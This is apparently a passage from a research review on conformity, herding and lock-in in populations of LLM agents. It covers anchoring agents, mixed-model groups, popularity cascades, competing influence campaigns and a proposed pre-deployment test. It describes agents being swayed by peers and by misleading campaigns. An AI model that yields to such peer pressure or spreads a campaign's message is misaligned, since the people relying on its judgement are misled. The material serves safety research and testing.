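Reasoning before answering avoided the other methods' trade-off between resistance and receptivity, but only on the MMLU subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer themselves. On those subjects, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On difficult science questions and obscure facts, it involved the same trade-off as the other methods. This fits Soffer and colleagues' finding that reasoning halved conformity on questions the models had already solved. Reasoning may help less with opinions, which often leave nothing to work out.

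These tests measured whether individual agents gave the right answer when their peers were scripted. Hussain and Nielbo didn't test populations of agents, so the interventions' effect on lock-in is still a prediction.

### Adding agents that set a good example

Committed agents can also move a group in a good direction. In the two-force model, the improvement lasts after they are gone only if the group has a stable state on the good side.

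Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested a similar intervention in a public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation. Ten agents each started with ten tokens and decided every round what share of their wealth to put into a common pool. The experimenters tripled the pool and divided it equally among the agents. An agent got back only 0.3 tokens for each token it contributed, so it earned most by keeping everything while the others contributed, but the group earned most if everyone contributed.

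Zero, one or two of the ten agents were "anchoring agents", programmed to contribute everything in every round. The rest ran GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek V3. Hu and colleagues also varied whether agents saw each member's contribution or only the average, and whether the agents knew the game would end after ten rounds.

Without anchoring agents, contributions typically started at about 55% of wealth and then fell, by an estimated 3.1 percentage points per round in the reference condition. One anchoring agent almost stopped the fall, and two turned it into a rise of about 1.2 points per round. Making individual contributions public helped about as much as one anchoring agent.

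After round ten, each agent kept only a summary of its beliefs and played a single round with "9 new strangers" and no anchoring agents. In general, agents from groups with anchoring agents contributed no more than agents from groups without them. The exception was that GPT-4.1 agents contributed more if they had played with two anchoring agents and public contributions. The model mattered much more than earlier exposure to anchoring agents. Gemini agents stayed generous, while GPT-4.1 agents contributed very little.

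Hu and colleagues conclude that agents complied without adopting cooperation as a value. The results show that cooperation depended on the setting, but adoption was unlikely to appear in this test because the models' weights never changed and agents could carry over only what they had written in their summaries. Moving agents to a group of strangers also leaves open whether the original group would have kept cooperating after its anchoring agents left, which is the question that matters for lock-in.

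Hu and colleagues' other evidence is that agents contributed less relative to what they expected from others when the group included anchoring agents, which they call free-riding. But even if nobody reacts, two anchoring agents in a group that otherwise contributes half raise the average contribution of an agent's nine companions by 11 points. An agent that raised its contributions, but by less than it raised its expectations, would count as free-riding more. "Misaligned" in this study means failing to contribute to the common good, a human standard.

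Fukui's English-speaking groups also improved when only some members had the safety instruction. Instructing the first two of the ten agents accounted for about 38% of the total improvement. A straight line fitted the results about as well as a curve, so they showed no clear sign of a tipping point.

### Mixing different models

Using several different models may be less effective than expected at preventing a shared bias from deciding the outcome, because the biases that De Marzo and colleagues measured were positively correlated between most models, especially within a family. A mixed group would therefore often have a bias that its members share, although models can still disagree on individual topics.

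The two-force model also suggests a problem when the biases are opposite. Suppose β = 2 for every agent, half run a model with h = 0.3 and half run one with h = −0.3. A population of either model alone would end up on its own favourite from any starting point. In the mixed population, the self-consistency equation becomes

m = ½{tanh[2(m + 0.3)] + tanh[2(m − 0.3)]}

The right side has a slope of about 1.42 at m = 0, so an even split is unstable. The group ends with about 96% of agents on whichever option gets ahead. Mixing the models cancels their biases but leaves their conformity, so the mixed group has two stable states where each model alone had only one.

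Mixing models works better if some of them lean strongly towards the right option. With β = 2, a population with h = 0.1 can become trapped, but replacing half of its agents with a model that has h = 0.5 removes the trap. These results come from calculations, not experiments, and assume that agents respond to a different model the same way they respond to their own.

Soffer and colleagues found that agents yield more to peers from their own group, which gives a reason to doubt that assumption. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar preference. When a central agent heard from two branches running different models, it agreed more often with the branch that ran its own model. Mixed groups also took longer to agree, which gives people more time to intervene but doesn't improve the final answer. Groups made up mostly of GPT-4o agents were consistently more accurate,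 so which models a developer chooses may matter more than how many different ones they use.

### Controlling what agents see

Hiding peers' choices from agents prevents them from conforming to those choices. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* with 13 models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent chose four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, agents in one population saw nothing about earlier recommendations, agents in eight others saw how many recommendations each song had, and agents in a further eight saw these counts with the songs listed in order of popularity.

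Hashemi and colleagues randomly split an independent population, whose agents saw no popularity counts, and the two halves recommended almost the same songs. Populations that saw the counts ended up with different favourites from one another, even though they ran the same model. In nearly every model, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity in the independent population did. Ordering the songs by popularity moved 12 of the 13 models further from their independent choices, so a developer who has to show counts can reduce the problem by listing the options in random order.

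The effect was weaker in models that scored higher on a general measure of capability. GPT-5 populations departed from what their agents chose alone about as much as people had in a similar experiment with real music, while Gemma 3 4B populations departed more than eight times as far. The comparison with people is loose because the human participants listened to different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them. "Misaligned" here means only that a population departs from what its agents choose alone.

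El and colleagues' agents got better at mathematics by reading one another's output, a benefit that isolated agents lose. Letting agents see one another's reasons is a compromise, but in Magistrali and Shani's experiments it also changed what the population chose before any attack.

### Correcting a campaign

A developer can also answer a misleading campaign with a corrective one. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) ran two campaigns, one supporting a claim and one opposing it, in populations of 30 agents that each read posts from four others. Each campaign could send 250 messages to randomly chosen agents over 25 rounds, either early, late or evenly throughout. Eight quiet rounds followed. An outside model rated each agent's opinion from −1 (complete rejection) to +1 (complete acceptance).

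Nasim and Fay compared the schedules using the claim that economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions. The table gives the supporting campaign's advantage over a matched population without campaigns.

| Supporting campaign | Opposing campaign | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | +0.06 |
| Early | Late | +0.15 |
| Late | Late | +0.03 |

The opposing campaign did best when it ran at the same time as the campaign it answered, whether early or late. No pair of schedules was stable, because one side could always gain by changing its own. In a standard numerical model of opinions with the same messages, both sides did best by waiting until the end. The differences between schedules are small, and the claim the campaigns argued over is contested, so the opposing side wasn't correcting a known falsehood. The result suggests that a correction should coincide with the campaign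 it answers, but it doesn't show how much a delay would weaken the correction when the facts are settled.

Opinions also drifted in populations without any campaign, by 0.15 towards rejecting the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and by the same amount towards accepting that vaccination has reduced child mortality. On the MMR claim, this drift made up about two fifths of the total change when both campaigns were running. Anyone who compared opinions only before and after the campaigns would have attributed the total change to them.

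Another error arose because the campaign agent assigned to support the MMR claim argued in 97% of its messages that the claim was false. The experiment therefore tested two corrective campaigns on that claim, and misinformation appeared weak partly because the agent refused to produce it. Both sides mostly argued as instructed on the emissions claim, so this error doesn't undermine the comparison of schedules.

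### Testing a population before deployment

De Marzo and colleagues call for safety evaluations that cover the behaviour of whole populations. They don't set out a procedure, but researchers have already tried the main parts of one.

| Part of the test | What it can reveal | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Several group sizes | Outcomes that small groups hide | Flint and colleagues, with two to a million agents |
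| Uneven starting points | A second stable state | De Marzo and colleagues, with about 95% of agents starting on the option they lean against |
| A control without interaction | How much of the change comes from peers | Hashemi and colleagues; Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues |
| A check after the pressure ends | Whether the change lasts | De Marzo and colleagues; Magistrali and Shani; Nasim and Fay |

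De Marzo and colleagues ran the uneven starts on 20 randomly chosen opinion pairs for each of nine models, ten times per pair. The boundary from the two-force model separated the pairs that stayed on the disfavoured option from those that recovered. None of the studies in the table combined all four parts, so using them together as a condition for release is still a proposal. It could work like this:

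1. Ask single agents for their decision many times, using the prompt they will have in deployment but no information from peers.
2. Run populations of several sizes from an even split and from large majorities on each side.
3. Add committed agents to some of these populations, and keep matched copies without them to measure drift.
4. Remove the committed agents and continue until opinions stop changing.

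The last step requires waiting because a group can be slow to leave the wrong option even when it isn't trapped there, as in the earlier example with h = 0.3.

Testers also need to run the same setup enough times, because identical populations of agents can reach different outcomes. If a setup goes wrong in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that the problem won't appear in any of twenty runs. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

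This procedure suits decisions with a short list of options, such as whether to escalate a security alert. Agents that write code or plan their own work can come up with options that testers didn't list. Testers could instead count these agents' harmful actions, and compare agents that share a message board with agents that do the same tasks alone.
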